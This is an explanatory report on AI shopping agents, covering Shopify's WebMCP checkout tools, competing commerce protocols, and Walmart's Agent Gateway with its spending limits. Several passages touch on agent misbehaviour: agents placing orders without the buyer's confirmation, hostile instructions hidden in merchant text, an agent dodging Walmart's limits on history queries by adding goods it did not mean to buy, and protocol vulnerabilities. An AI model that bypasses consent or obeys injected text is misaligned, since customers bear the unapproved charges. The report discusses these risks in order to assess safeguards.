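An agent can work in the customer's own browser, on the page the customer has open, instead of contacting the shop's servers directly. Shopify extended its tools for such agents to the checkout on 28 September 2026, the day before Southern reported the change. *Shopify lets AI agents place orders, NZ stores switched on* (McSaveney, 2026) explains that the earlier tools let an agent search a shop and fill a cart. The new ones let it change the delivery address, apply a discount code and, once the customer agrees, place the order.

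### Tools that belong to a web page

The tools use WebMCP, a proposed web standard. A page that supports it registers tools with the browser, described in much the same way as those on an MCP server, and an agent in that browser can list and call them. To read the checkout, its code might look like this:

```
const tools = await document.modelContext.getTools();
const tool  = tools.find(t => t.name === "get_checkout");
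const reply = await document.modelContext.executeTool(tool, '{}');
```

The first line corresponds to MCP's `tools/list` request, and the last to `tools/call`. Real code should also check which window and website the tool comes from, so the agent does not call a tool of the same name from another site.

An MCP server has its own internet address, so an agent can call it without opening the shop's website. WebMCP tools work only on an open page and act on the customer's live session. If the agent adds detergent, the detergent goes into the cart the customer sees. If the shop's site opens a panel of special offers when an item is added, the panel opens for the agent too.

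Shopify's *Shipping WebMCP tools for storefronts and Checkout* (2026) argues that this arrangement lets shops keep their branding and their relationship with the customer. In Shopify's benchmark, an agent with WebMCP tools took 10.3 seconds per checkout, compared with 27.4 seconds for an agent that operated the page, and cost 58% less to run. It succeeded in all 60 attempts, while the agent that operated the page succeeded in 56 of 60.

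Shopify ran the benchmark in its own test shops, but the gain in speed is believable because Steiner and colleagues found a larger one with MCP tools. The gain in reliability is less certain. If both methods were equally reliable, all four failures would still occur with the same method about 12% of the time.

### The tools before and after September

Shopify added the first tools without telling its merchants. In July, nekuda reported in *Shopify Stores are Getting WebMCP* that it had found identical tools on the sites of Reebok, Steve Madden, Fenty Beauty and other brands. Shopify announced the tools on 5 August in *WebMCP support for Liquid and Hydrogen storefronts* (2026), which lists ten. The checkout tools followed in September.

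| Tool | What the agent supplies | Result | Since |
|---|---|---|---|
| `search_catalog` | Search words | Matching products, with prices and availability | August |
| `browse_store` | A collection, if it wants a particular one | The shop's collections, or the products in one | August |
| `get_product` | A product | Its variants, prices and stock | August |
| `show_variant` | A variant, or an option such as a colour | The product page, with that variant selected | August |
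| `get_cart` | Nothing | Items, quantities and totals | August |
| `update_cart` | Items and quantities | The changed cart | August |
| `cancel_cart` | Nothing | An empty cart | August |
| `proceed_to_checkout` | Nothing | The tab moves to the checkout | August |
| `manage_orders` | Nothing | The tab moves to the order history | August |
| `search_shop_policies_and_faqs` | A question | An answer from the shop's own content | August |
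| `get_checkout` | Nothing | The current checkout, or the receipt after the order | September |
| `update_checkout` | Contact details, delivery, discount codes, payment | The updated checkout | September |
| `complete_checkout` | The instruction to place the order | The completed checkout, or an error | September |
| `navigate_to_storefront` | Nothing | The tab returns to the shop | September |

The agent can also use `update_checkout` to fill in extra fields that some orders need, such as the personal customs code for a delivery to South Korea.

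Shopify kept changing the tools after September. In the October version of its reference page, *WebMCP tools*, an agent could use `update_cart` to add or remove single items. In the late-November version, *Web MCP tools*, the agent has to send the complete list of goods, and the tool removes anything missing from it. If the customer has changed the cart in the meantime, for example by adding sponges, the tool returns the cart's current contents without changing them, so the agent can include the sponges in its next request.

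The November version also has a separate tool for creating a cart, a replacement for the question-answering tool, and `navigate_checkout`, which moves between the steps of Shopify's older three-page checkout. It also adds `get_ucp_profile`, which fetches the shop's UCP profile so an agent that starts in the browser can continue the purchase through the shop's servers.

### The $42 order in a browser tab

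Suppose the household-goods shop runs on Shopify and the customer has its website open. With the November tools, the order would go roughly as follows:

1. The agent finds the detergent and the dishwasher tablets with `search_catalog` and puts both in a cart. The goods cost $35.
2. It calls `proceed_to_checkout`. The tab moves to the checkout page, where the available tools change, so the agent fetches the list again.
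3. It calls `update_checkout` with the customer's address and standard delivery. The shop runs its normal checks, the page changes in front of the customer, and the agent receives a total of $42.
4. The agent compares the total with the $50 limit, shows the customer the order and asks for permission to place it.
5. The customer agrees to pay with a card saved in Shop Pay, Shopify's digital wallet, and the agent calls `complete_checkout`.
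6. If the bank asks for a 3D Secure check, the customer completes it in the same tab. The agent then calls `get_checkout` to see whether the order went through.

If only express delivery is left and the total comes to $53, the agent cannot remove the tablets at the checkout, because `update_checkout` ignores changes to the items. It has to go back to the shop, change the cart and return to the checkout. An agent that sends `update_checkout` a shorter list without reading the reply could wrongly treat the tablets as removed.

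The checkout has no tool for cancelling, either. If the customer refuses the $53 order, the agent can leave the checkout page and empty the cart.

### Whether an agent could skip the confirmation

An agent could probably place some orders without the customer's permission. According to McSaveney, Shopify tells developers to have their agents show the customer the current order and total, and get permission before placing it. Shopify's reference describes `complete_checkout` as placing the order after the buyer confirms it, but does not mention any proof of consent the agent must supply, such as an AP2 mandate. Unless the checkout makes some further check, a badly built agent could call the tool before the buyer confirms.

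The payment rules stop some unwanted orders. An agent can use a card already saved with Shop Pay, but it cannot enter a new card number. It can fill in a guest's billing address, but the guest has to choose the payment method. A customer may also have to log in to Shop Pay, pass a bank's security check or complete a review step that the shop requires. Customers are most at risk of an unwanted order if they have already logged in to Shop Pay and their bank does not ask for confirmation.

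The open checkout page offers some protection because it shows the real total, whatever the AI model writes. The trusted screen that UCP requires does the same, but the checkout page helps only if the customer is looking at it. Shopify expects some agents to work mostly in the background, or in a browser on a remote server, until they need the customer's attention.

An agent that operates web pages can press the payment button itself, so the risk of unapproved orders exists with or without WebMCP. Shopify tells agents not to bypass a tool by using the page's controls. It also warns that text from merchants and other companies may contain hostile instructions, but both warnings help only if developers follow them.

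### Which browsers, agents and shops support it

Agents can use WebMCP only in browsers based on Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome and Edge. Engineers at Google and Microsoft drafted the proposal, and Shopify is helping to shape it. Chrome has been testing it since June in an origin trial, which lets websites use an unfinished browser feature. The details are still changing. Chrome 153 accepts a tool's inputs only as a string of text, as in the code above, but Chrome 155 is due to accept structured objects and start phasing out strings.

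OpenAI added support for WebMCP on 25 August, when it introduced "Site tools" in the browser built into ChatGPT's desktop app, according to Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites*. By mid-October, Google had announced auto browse, its agent in Chrome, only for paying subscribers in the United States and India. Many shops therefore had the tools but no customers who could use them.

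Every shop built with Liquid, the template language of Shopify's ordinary online stores, has the tools by default. So do shops built with the October release of Hydrogen, Shopify's toolkit for custom websites, if they load Shopify's scripts. Developers using Hydrogen can turn the tools off by setting `webMcp` to `false`, but this may not affect the checkout, which registers its own tools. McSaveney found no documented way to turn the tools off in Liquid shops.

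Shopify's *Carts and checkout for agents* says the tools are unavailable for some checkouts, including business-to-business orders, checkouts inside mobile apps, and orders that contain another shop's goods. The customer must finish these on the page, and must also provide there any input that a merchant's add-on apps require during checkout. A merchant can therefore stall an agent by accident, and McSaveney advises shops to review their newsletter pop-ups and age checks.

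McSaveney contrasts Shopify's openness with Amazon's treatment of Meta's agent, Muse. Amazon began blocking Muse on 21 September, complaining that it did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' login details. The same day, Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, announced that Muse would be able to pay with Shop Pay in every Shopify store. Shopify still asks browser agents to identify themselves by signing their requests with Web Bot Auth, the proposal that Visa's TAP builds on, and how much access an agent gets depends on how it identifies itself.

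### Shopify's services for agents outside the browser

Shopify recommends WebMCP only for agents that already work in the customer's browser. It offers other routes to agents that run elsewhere:

| Route | Where the agent runs | What it needs | Who places the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout WebMCP | The customer's browser | A signature on the browser's requests | The agent, after the customer confirms |
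| Shop MCP | The agent's own app or server | No API key or UCP profile | The agent, if the customer has signed in with Shop and confirms; otherwise the customer |
| Checkout MCP | The agent's own server | An access token or signed requests | The agent, if Shopify permits it; otherwise the customer |
| Permalink | Anywhere | The shop's link address and the chosen goods | The customer |

**Shop MCP** is Shopify's main recommendation for new agents. Radar Digital's *Shopify launches Shop MCP for purchases with AI agents* (2026) reported on 14 October that it had 17 tools and also let agents pay at shops outside Shopify's platform. According to Shopify's *Build shopping into your agent*, it covers search, carts, checkout and order history, with a separate checkout for each merchant. Agent makers can earn commission on sales, which gives them a reason to favour shops that pay it.

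Shop MCP is better than WebMCP for comparing shops because it searches across merchants. With WebMCP, a browser agent's `search_catalog` covers only the shop in the open tab, so the agent has to open each shop it compares. Developers who want to rank the products themselves can use the Global Catalog MCP server, which covers all Shopify merchants, or the Storefront Catalog MCP server, which covers a single shop.

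**Checkout MCP** gives an agent more control, because its developer's server creates the checkout and can change the items until checkout is complete. If delivery raised the total to $53, the agent could remove the tablets without going back to the cart. But Shopify has to approve any agent that completes orders this way. In an August forum post titled *How can a Token-tier UCP client obtain permission to call complete_checkout?*, a developer described being refused. The developer's agent had submitted payment details to a shop that advertised card payments and Shop Pay. Shopify discarded the details without charging anything and returned a link to the shop's own checkout.

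**Permalinks** are the simplest option. The agent builds a link that opens a shop's checkout with the chosen goods already in it, and the customer completes the purchase.

Outside the browser, customers can also let an agent pay without their confirmation. Shopify's *Using Shop with personal AI agents* describes a "Pay without approval" setting with a weekly, monthly or total budget. With a budget of $100 a month, the agent could still spend $98 on a single order, so the budget does not replace the customer's $50 limit on each purchase. The agent charges the card the customer used last and tries the other saved cards if that payment fails, so the purchase may go on a card the customer did not expect.

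### Why this is not another commerce protocol

For the September release, Shopify wrote the tools and installed them in its shops, but added no new rules for other companies to adopt. In its changelog, which McSaveney quotes, Shopify said that the tools "don't expose a new API or require merchant configuration". WebMCP is not specific to shopping, and a library could use it for book reservations. The checkout data follows UCP, which Shopify helped to develop, so `get_checkout` returns the same kind of record in a browser as it does from a server.

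This release provides no checkout tools for shops on other platforms. Their developers or platforms would have to write their own, although they could reuse UCP's data format. The day after Shopify's August announcement, Cloudflare previewed a service that adds WebMCP at the edge of its network, which might spare some shops from rebuilding their pages.

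## Where the protocols compete and where they work together

Shopify's browser tools run on WebMCP and return data in UCP's format, so one purchase can use both standards without conflict. Protocols combine in this way when one supplies something the other lacks. Not all pairs fit together so well, and two protocols compete when a business gains little by supporting both.

### The protocols and the steps of a purchase

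In the table below, a dash means that the protocol leaves the step mostly to others.

| Step | MCP | PAP | UCP | ACP | AP2 | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | — | Discovery file | Shop's profile | Sign-up with each AI company | — | — |
| Sign-in | Optional OAuth | OAuth, or a guest session | Optional OAuth (identity linking) | — | — | Can help identify the customer |
| Catalogue | Shop's own tools | Shop's website, APIs or agent | Search and lookup | Product feed | — | — |
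| Cart | Shop's own tools | — | Cart and checkout | Cart and checkout | — | — |
| Agent recognition | — | Session token | Signature, checked against the agent's profile | Each shop chooses its agents | Agent's key in the mandate | Signature, checked against Visa's directory |
| Payment authority | — | — | Payment handler, with AP2 as an option | Limited payment token | Signed mandates | Can carry payment data |
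| After-sale service | Shop's own tools | Shop's own agent | Order and refund records | — | Signed receipts for disputes | — |

UCP is the only protocol with an entry in every row, though it relies on payment companies, and sometimes on AP2, to handle payment. Protocols can compete wherever a row has several entries, but some rows matter more to a merchant than others. According to Ecommerce Guide, the choices that bind a merchant are which company keeps the customer's payment details and which one owns the order, while methods of reading a catalogue vary less.

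### Which pairs compete

**UCP and ACP** compete most directly. Once the household-goods shop can take the $42 order through UCP, ACP only gives it another way to take the same order. ACP could bring the shop customers from ChatGPT, but those customers have paid outside ChatGPT since OpenAI removed Instant Checkout, so a shop has less reason to build ACP's checkout.

If a second checkout cost the shop $20,000 a year to maintain and the shop earned $6 on an order like the one in the example (both figures are invented), it would need more than 3,300 extra orders a year to cover that cost. That is a lot for a small shop but trivial for a large chain.

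Digital Applied is more optimistic and says UCP, ACP and AP2 are designed to be used in layers, with ACP carrying out the payment for a cart built through UCP. This is right about AP2 but less convincing about ACP, because UCP has its own checkout and can take payment without ACP. Eco's *Agent Payment Protocols Compared* (2026) reports that most systems in use in April combined two or three protocols. Only two of the six protocols it compared define a checkout, so a shop could easily combine three without running UCP and ACP together.

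**PAP and UCP's identity linking** overlap at sign-in, since both use OAuth to connect an agent to the customer's account. If a shop already links accounts through UCP, PAP's sign-in adds little. The rest of PAP could still be useful, for example by letting the customer's agent discuss a return with the shop's agent. PAP would also make the shop easier for Meta's Muse to deal with, because Muse looks for a PAP file first. A business that doesn't sell from a cart, such as Mercury, has a clearer reason to choose PAP.

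A shop that supports both UCP and PAP has to keep two sets of permissions consistent. A customer might let an agent manage checkouts through UCP and later give the same agent read-only access through PAP. The customer may believe the agent can no longer buy anything, but the older permission still works unless the shop connects the two records. PAP's commerce extension might solve this problem or add to the overlap.

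TAP and AP2 work well together because TAP identifies the agent and AP2 proves that the customer allowed the purchase. Each competes more directly with other systems. Mastercard's directory of agents does the same job as Visa's, and ACP's limited token does part of the job of an AP2 mandate.

The tracker poppy.md rates PAP's overlap with both TAP and PACT as high, which seems too strong for TAP. A PAP sign-in connects an agent to a customer, whereas a TAP signature identifies the agent on each request, even if no customer has signed in. TAP would be more useful to a shop deciding whether to let an unfamiliar agent browse.

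**MCP** competes with almost none of the other protocols, because it carries messages and they define what the messages mean. UCP and ACP can both run over MCP, a PAP discovery file can list an MCP server, and a UCP checkout sent over MCP can include an AP2 mandate. TAP is used to sign web requests, so in principle a shop could also ask for a TAP signature on requests that carry MCP messages.

The exception is a shop that writes its own cart and ordering tools for MCP. It has less need for UCP, but every agent then has to work with tools that no other shop uses. Agent developers are more likely to accept that for a very large retailer than for the household-goods shop.

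Protocols designed to work together can still fail where they connect. The Agentic AI Foundation cites research from July 2026 that found 33 protocol vulnerabilities across three agentic commerce platforms. The attacks exploited weak checks throughout the payment process and worked whichever AI model the agent used. The foundation therefore wants security tests that span multiple protocols. In the $42 order, AP2's list of goods protects the customer only if the shop's software compares it with the cart that UCP produced.

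### Who has joined what

Many companies support several protocols. The table covers six of them and is not a complete record of their memberships.

| Company | Helped to create or helps to run | Has also joined or used |
|---|---|---|
| Stripe | ACP, UCP | PAP, TAP, Mastercard's Agent Pay for Machines |
| Shopify | UCP | PAP, TAP, the Agentic AI Foundation |
| Walmart | UCP | PAP, and ACP through Instant Checkout |
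| OpenAI | ACP | PAP, the Agentic AI Foundation |
| Google | UCP, AP2 | The Agentic AI Foundation |
| Visa | TAP | PAP, the Agentic Payments Alliance |

Meta helped to create PAP and helps to oversee UCP.

A company may join two protocols because it finds them compatible, or to hedge because it doesn't know which will succeed. Hedging is more likely if the two do the same job. PAP and TAP do different jobs, so hedging isn't needed to explain why Stripe joined both. Its roles in UCP and ACP look more like hedging, although a payments company also has an ordinary reason to support the protocols its merchants sell through.

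The same ambiguity affects payment processors. PYMNTS's *Fiserv Integrates Mastercard Agent Pay Into Merchant Platform* interprets Fiserv's support for both Visa's and Mastercard's schemes as a decision not to back a single network. But Fiserv's merchants generally want to accept both kinds of card, so Fiserv would need both schemes even if it were certain that both would last.

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, is a clearer case of hedging. American Banker's *Mastercard, Visa embrace agentic AI* lists it among Visa's partners for TAP. Coinbase also developed its own open standard for agent payments, x402, and joined Mastercard's Agent Pay for Machines. OKX joined the same Mastercard scheme while promoting its own Agent Payments Protocol. Solana Compass sees this as a sign that the industry does not yet know which protocols will matter.

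Walmart's two main memberships, of UCP and PAP, mostly complement each other and overlap only in linking accounts.

Membership is weak evidence of whether protocols compete or work together because it requires little commitment. A PAP design partner may only test a draft. Software that uses two protocols in the same shop is better evidence. Shopify stores publish both a UCP profile and a PAP discovery file, and merchants did not have to build either. This shows that the two protocols can coexist on a large scale, but not how often an agent uses both in one purchase.

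### The Agentic Payments Alliance

Companies have also formed groups to reduce the number of incompatible systems. Rain announced the Agentic Payments Alliance on 18 August 2026. The company helps businesses issue payment cards funded by stablecoins, which are digital currencies designed to hold a steady value. According to American Banker's *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group*, Rain kept hearing the same questions about protocols and risks in separate discussions with clients and partners, and wanted to bring those discussions together.

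The alliance has 26 founding members. They include Visa, Mastercard, the payment processors Fiserv and Shift4, the money-transfer company Remitly, and many cryptocurrency businesses, such as Circle, Solana, Fireblocks and Uniswap Labs. None of the members is a retailer or a company that makes the leading AI models. *Rain launches payments alliance for agentic commerce* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that the founders will write the charter together and that no single company will control the group.

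The alliance has a broad remit. According to Electronic Payments International, Rain considers three problems unsolved: how to authorise agents to pay, detect fraud, and extend loyalty schemes to agents' purchases. East & Partners' *Visa, Mastercard and Fiserv Among Founding Members of New Agentic Payments Alliance* (2026) lists the alliance's early priorities as shared research, frameworks for identity and authorisation, and lobbying on regulation.

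We have found no specification or research from the alliance since August. This is not surprising, since the group still had to write its charter, but the FIDO Alliance and EMVCo are already working on some of the same problems.

Visa and Mastercard are also working with Ant International on a "Know-Your-Agent" framework, according to The Straits Times' *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* (2026). The framework is supposed to help card networks and digital wallets recognise one another's trusted agents, while each company keeps its own risk controls. If it works, an agent's developer might not have to prove the same facts to every network. The Agentic Payments Alliance will have to add something useful, and including so many cryptocurrency companies may be its best chance of doing so.

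### Joint work by rival AI companies

PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (22 November 2026) reported that rival AI companies were working together on protocols for agents because they considered communication between agents essential. It is unclear which companies are involved, what exactly the work covers, and whether it has produced anything. The stated aim is closer to that of A2A, the general standard for messages between agents, than to that of a checkout or payment protocol.

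The November report may be referring to the Agentic AI Foundation or to something new. The foundation has brought rivals together since December 2025. By August it had grown from fewer than 40 members to more than 250, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported that A2A was moving to the foundation, where it would join MCP. OpenAI has explained its participation in terms similar to the report's, arguing that agents could end up in incompatible silos without common conventions and neutral governance.

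Unlike the November effort, the foundation has a known output. It hosted ten projects after adding four on 22 October, according to EconoTimes' *Agentic AI Foundation Adds Four Projects to Reach 10 Hosted Initiatives* (2026). None of the four is about shopping. OpenAI contributed one, Open Responses, which gives applications a common way to exchange requests with different companies' models. The other three cover reusable guidance for agents, training environments, and running tasks in isolation.

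AI companies have reason to cooperate on general standards because any company's agent is more useful if it can call tools and exchange messages with other agents. Checkout is more contentious because the company that controls it may be able to charge a fee, as OpenAI did with Instant Checkout.

### Will several protocols last?

In its guide to the protocols, PYMNTS suggests that merchants' biggest mistake may be waiting for one to win, because there probably won't be a single winner. The best argument for this forecast is that the protocols do different jobs. Fintech Brainfood's *The Agentic Payments Map* makes the same point about payments, distinguishing between protocols for buying from merchants and protocols for paying invoices between businesses. A shop that sells only to the public, for example, has no reason to care which invoice protocol succeeds.

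The main objection is cost. PayPal's *What Merchants Need to Know About Agentic Commerce* argues that very few merchants can build and maintain direct connections to every AI model, protocol and place to shop. PayPal has an interest in this claim because merchants who can't manage the connections themselves may pay a company like PayPal to do it. The claim is still plausible for small shops, especially when a new version can break existing software, as UCP's August release did. The AP2 documentation also warns that separate proprietary systems create work for merchants and prevent banks from assessing risk consistently.

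In *Autonomous issue No. 2*, the newsletter writer hectormart imagines a company's agent that checks stock, confirms the price and writes a purchase order, but then cannot pay. The payment system it needs requires Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, the company's payment processor supports Visa's framework, and the agent runs on a platform built for UCP. Hectormart insists that this is already happening but cites no documented case. UCP is unlikely to be the cause, because it lets each payment handler set its own rules. The mismatch is between the two card networks, and a processor that supports both, as Fiserv does, could remove it.

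Translation layers such as Adyen's help several protocols survive by making it cheaper to support them all, and Shopify does much of the same work for its merchants. The cost then falls mainly on shops that run their own systems. A translation layer can't supply information that one side never sends, so if an agent sends no signed mandate, the layer can't create the customer's approval.

### The case for UCP

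UCP has the best claim to become the main shopping protocol. It covers the most steps, and even Stripe, which released ACP with OpenAI, helps run it. Shopify's merchants get UCP with their shops, and ACP has lost its best-known checkout service. If a shop can afford to build only one checkout for agents, UCP looks like the safer choice.

This case has stronger evidence of support than of use. There are no good public figures for how many purchases agents complete through each protocol, and council seats and automatically published profiles are not evidence of sales. UCP's largest supporters can also send customers elsewhere. Amazon sits on UCP's technical council but has blocked Muse from its own store, so a common protocol does not guarantee agents access to a store.

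Even if every shop adopted UCP, some of the other protocols would remain. Shops might still want Visa's or Mastercard's help recognising agents, and a customer who isn't present to approve a purchase would still need something like an AP2 mandate. UCP is therefore more likely to dominate the cart and checkout than the whole purchase.

### Control of identity, permissions and payment

Other commentators think the choice of protocol matters less than who decides what agents may do. Neely made this argument about PAP's default permissions. PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026) argues similarly that in payments between businesses, the most valuable position is moving to whoever determines what the software is allowed to do.

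Forkast divides agent payments into layers and places the real competition in the authorisation layer, above the one where money moves. Visa scores agents, Mastercard issues credentials to them, Stripe limits their payment tokens, and the FIDO Alliance is developing a way for them to authenticate. Forkast describes these as proprietary systems that do not work together, but the FIDO Alliance's members develop specifications jointly. The Know-Your-Agent framework could also connect some of the systems. But if each network keeps its own risk controls, two networks could agree on who runs an agent and still disagree on whether to accept its $42 payment.

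Webster (2026), in *As AI Assistants Fight Over Shoppers, Infrastructure Gets Paid Either Way*, expects the profit to go to companies that handle payment, delivery and any problems with an order, whichever assistant the customer uses. She compares these companies with the shipping container, which in 1956 cut the cost of loading a ship from about $5.86 a ton to 16 cents. The comparison also supports common standards, because the savings could spread only once ports, ships and lorries were able to handle the same containers.

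The evidence so far suggests that control matters more than the choice of protocol, since in three cases one company's decision had more immediate effect than the details of a specification. Visa's link with ChatGPT opened Visa's merchants to agents without each merchant having to adopt a checkout protocol. Meta changed a default, which made every Muse user's agent look for a PAP file. OpenAI ended the main public test of ACP by removing one feature.

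The protocol still affects how much control a customer can have, since AP2 can express a $50 limit and PAP's draft 0.1 could not.

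## How Walmart's Agent Gateway works

On 21 October 2026, Walmart announced three things for outside AI agents. The Agent Gateway connects agents to Walmart's systems through MCP. Agent Profiles will let customers decide what each agent may do in their Walmart account, and new agent terms set rules for the agents' behaviour. Only the Gateway was open in October, and only to companies and developers that Walmart had invited. Walmart had promised most of the protections for customers but had not yet introduced them.

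### What is available and what is planned

Reuters reported that Walmart had launched the Gateway to let assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Muse search for and buy products, but this does not show that all three were connected. EconoTimes' *Walmart Prepares AI Shopping Gateway With Customer Purchase Controls* (2026) describes a beta version for companies and developers, so customers could not switch it on themselves.

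Agent Profiles were due within a month of the announcement, by around 21 November. PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026) still gave November as the launch date on 29 October. There appears to be no public report of a launch by early December, so Walmart may have released the profiles quietly or missed its target.

Muse may already be using Walmart's product data. On 3 December, Manic (2026) wrote in the present tense that Walmart decides which products Muse can choose from (*Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It*). This wording suggests that the two companies have a working connection, but it doesn't suggest that customers have the new spending controls.

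Accounts also differ on Sam's Club, Walmart's chain of membership warehouses. Reuters includes it among the systems that agents can reach through the Gateway, while Sunil's *Walmart lets AI agents shop for customers* (2026) says Walmart plans to extend the tools to Sam's Club. Both could be right if the Gateway covers Sam's Club from the start and the profiles come later.

The potential audience is large. Any Walmart account holder will be able to use the tools without paying for Walmart+, the company's membership scheme. According to The Straits Times, people had downloaded Muse more than 10 million times since its launch in September, although only in the United States and Canada. OpenAI also launched its own always-on agents, Dots, in September. On the day of Walmart's announcement, Anthropic previewed Claude Duet, an agent that can buy things online with the user's approval.

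David Bellinger, an analyst at the bank Mizuho, told clients that Walmart's tools gave confidence in a kind of shopping that was still "experimental". His note is evidence of how investors received the announcement, but not of how well the tools work.

### The $42 order at Walmart

Suppose the customer in the example shops at Walmart, uses an agent with access to the Gateway, and has a working Agent Profile. Walmart's public statements suggest a purchase along these lines:

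1. The customer links the agent to their Walmart account, where it gets its own profile, and sets a $50 limit.
2. The agent connects to the Gateway's MCP server and asks for the list of tools.
3. It searches for detergent and dishwasher tablets. Walmart returns a selection of products.
4. The agent chooses the goods, and Walmart returns a total of $42, including any offers and fees.
5. Walmart compares the order with the profile's rules, then accepts it or asks the customer to confirm.
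6. Walmart charges the payment method in the customer's account. The agent never receives the card details.
7. The order appears in the agent's record, apart from the customer's own purchases.

Walmart has promised features such as hidden card details and separate records, but has said little publicly about the tools that provide them. For example, it has not said how the agent signs in, though OAuth would be the obvious method.

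If the agent can neither see the card nor change the payment method, Walmart presumably charges a card that the customer has already saved. The agent would then have no payment token that a thief could steal and use at another shop. If the saved card had expired, the customer would have to replace it because the agent could not.

**Prices and fees.** Walmart says that agents will see the same prices as people. EconoTimes quotes Walmart's slogan for the policy, "We price products, not people." The company also says it will show applicable fees before the purchase, so an agent could compare the full $42 with the $50 limit. Agents could rarely do this at the merchants that de Valois-Franklin and colleagues probed.

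The policy also limits who can pay for an agent's services. In a PYMNTS survey, 80% of merchants said they expect to pay a fee or commission on agents' sales. If Walmart paid one, adding the cost only to orders from agents would break its promise, but it could raise prices for everybody or accept a smaller profit. Walmart has not announced any such fee.

Even when prices are equal, an agent may not see the best product. Manic points out that neither shoppers nor sellers can see how Walmart ranks the products it gives to Muse. If the Gateway returned 10 detergents and the cheapest suitable one ranked 11th, the agent might truthfully report that it had picked the cheapest one it saw.

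An agent that operates Walmart's website also depends on Walmart's ranking, but the customer can open the same page and look further down. When the agent calls a tool instead, the list goes straight to the agent. The agent could rely less on the ranking by searching several times with different words or by checking another shop, but it still could not tell whether Walmart ranked a product first because it suited the customer or because it earned Walmart more.

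### Finding the usual brand without the purchase history

Walmart already knows which detergent the customer normally buys. It says the Gateway can help an agent find such items without giving the agent the customer's wider shopping history. Sunil quotes Walmart's example of a customer who tends to buy sourdough bread or a particular brand of milk.

The simplest way to do this is to keep the history on Walmart's servers and send back only the answer. In the exchange below, the tool and the product are invented:

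```
Request:
{ "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "find_usual_item",
    "arguments": { "item": "laundry detergent" } } }

Result:
{ "id": "W-881",
  "name": "Laundry detergent, 2 litres",
  "price": 14.00,
  "usual_choice": true }
```

Before replying, Walmart's server searches the customer's past orders for the detergent they buy most often. It sends the agent only the product's identity, without showing when or how often the customer bought it or what else was in those orders.

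This would protect privacy better than letting an agent sign in with the customer's password and open every past order. Each answer would still reveal a small part of the history. An agent that asked for the customer's usual nappies, allergy tablets and cat food could infer that the household has a baby, a cat and someone with allergies. Walmart would have to limit such questions, for example by answering only when the agent is filling a cart, but an agent could get around that limit by adding goods it did not plan to buy.

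Walmart's promise covers only what Walmart sends through its own tools, and the agent may also have other ways to get the same facts. It has a record of its own purchases, which would be a useful history after a year of weekly orders. Claude Duet works across a user's connected apps, so if one of them is email, the agent might be able to read Walmart's order confirmations.

The wording of the promise also varies. According to the statement Sunil quotes, Walmart "will help the agent find those usual items", while EconoTimes reports only that agents may be able to find them. No public test has measured how well the feature works or how much an agent can learn from it.

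Walmart also benefits when the agent receives one item at a time, because an agent with the customer's full history could work out everything the customer needs each month and look for a cheaper shop. Once the agent knows the brand of detergent, though, nothing technical stops it from searching for that brand elsewhere.

### What an Agent Profile controls

Each agent gets its own profile, so a customer who uses both Muse and ChatGPT can tell which one ordered an item. Without separate profiles, the customer could mistake an agent's unwanted purchase for one made by another member of the household.

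By default, the customer must approve every purchase. The customer can instead let the agent buy on its own up to a limit, such as Walmart's examples of $50, $100 and $200. The customer can revoke the agent's access or delete its profile at any time. That should prevent new orders, but the customer may still have to cancel or return anything the agent has already bought.

The customer also has to notice a problem before revoking access, and an agent allowed to buy on its own could place several orders before anyone checked its record.

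Walmart compares a profile to an authorised user on a credit card, according to The Straits Times. Both let somebody else spend from the customer's account under a separate record. A cardholder normally has to pay for whatever an authorised user buys, even things the cardholder would never have chosen, so the comparison suggests that customers might also have to pay for an agent's mistakes.

It is also unclear where the customer will approve an order. Walmart could show the order in its own app, which would work like the trusted screens in UCP and AP2, or let the agent describe it in conversation.

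### Testing the $50 limit

Walmart does not appear to have published whether the limit applies to each order or to an agent's total spending over a period. The table shows what should happen in each case, based on Walmart's description of the controls.

| Order | Approval for every order | $50 limit on each order | $50 limit over a period |
|---|---|---|---|
| One order for $42 | Waits for the customer | Can go through | Can go through |
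| Delivery raises the total to $53 | The customer sees $53 and can refuse | Should not go through without the customer | Should not go through without the customer |
| Two orders for $42 in a row | The customer approves or refuses each one | Both can go through, for $84 in all | The second should not go through without the customer |

The $42 order is within the limit, but EconoTimes reports that Walmart may still ask for another confirmation. Walmart could do this for orders that look unusual, such as a first purchase by a new agent or a delivery to a new address. This adds safety, but the customer can't be sure that an order within the limit will go through without them. If they are on a flight when Walmart asks, the detergent has to wait, which is what they set the limit to avoid.

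Walmart can stop the $53 order even if the agent makes a mistake, because it knows the spending limit as well as the total. A shop that uses the basic UCP or ACP checkout can't do this because it doesn't know the limit.

This works only if Walmart compares the full $53 with the limit. If it compared only the $35 price of the goods, the order would pass. Customers would reasonably expect a spending limit to include everything they pay, but Walmart has not published the rule, so this remains an assumption.

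Walmart also has not explained what happens to an order above the limit. It could reject the order or ask the customer to approve it. Either would protect the budget, but asking would be more useful, because a customer who has run out of detergent might prefer to pay the extra $3.

The published descriptions are too imprecise to settle whether Walmart applies the spending limit to each order or to a running total, a difference that matters most in a case like the two $42 orders. EconoTimes writes of an order being within the limit, which suggests that Walmart checks each order separately. PYMNTS writes that customers can cap an agent's spending, and Sunil refers to a budget, which both sound more like a running total. The comparison with a credit card also suggests a running total, since a card's limit covers the whole balance.

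If the limit applies to each order, an agent could buy $420 worth of goods in ten orders without exceeding it. An agent could also accidentally repeat an order after a dropped connection. Walmart could catch the duplicate with its extra confirmation, but it has not promised to.

If the limit applies over a period, the length of the period also matters. A $50 weekly limit allows about $2,600 of spending a year, while a $50 limit that never renews allows only one $42 order before the customer has to change the limit. Shopify's budget for payments without approval is clearer because the customer chooses the period.

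Separate profiles also allow two agents to place the same order without either exceeding its limit. For example, if Muse and ChatGPT each have a $50 limit, both can order the same household goods for $42. The customer would need a limit for the whole account to prevent this, but Walmart's announcement mentions only limits for individual agents.

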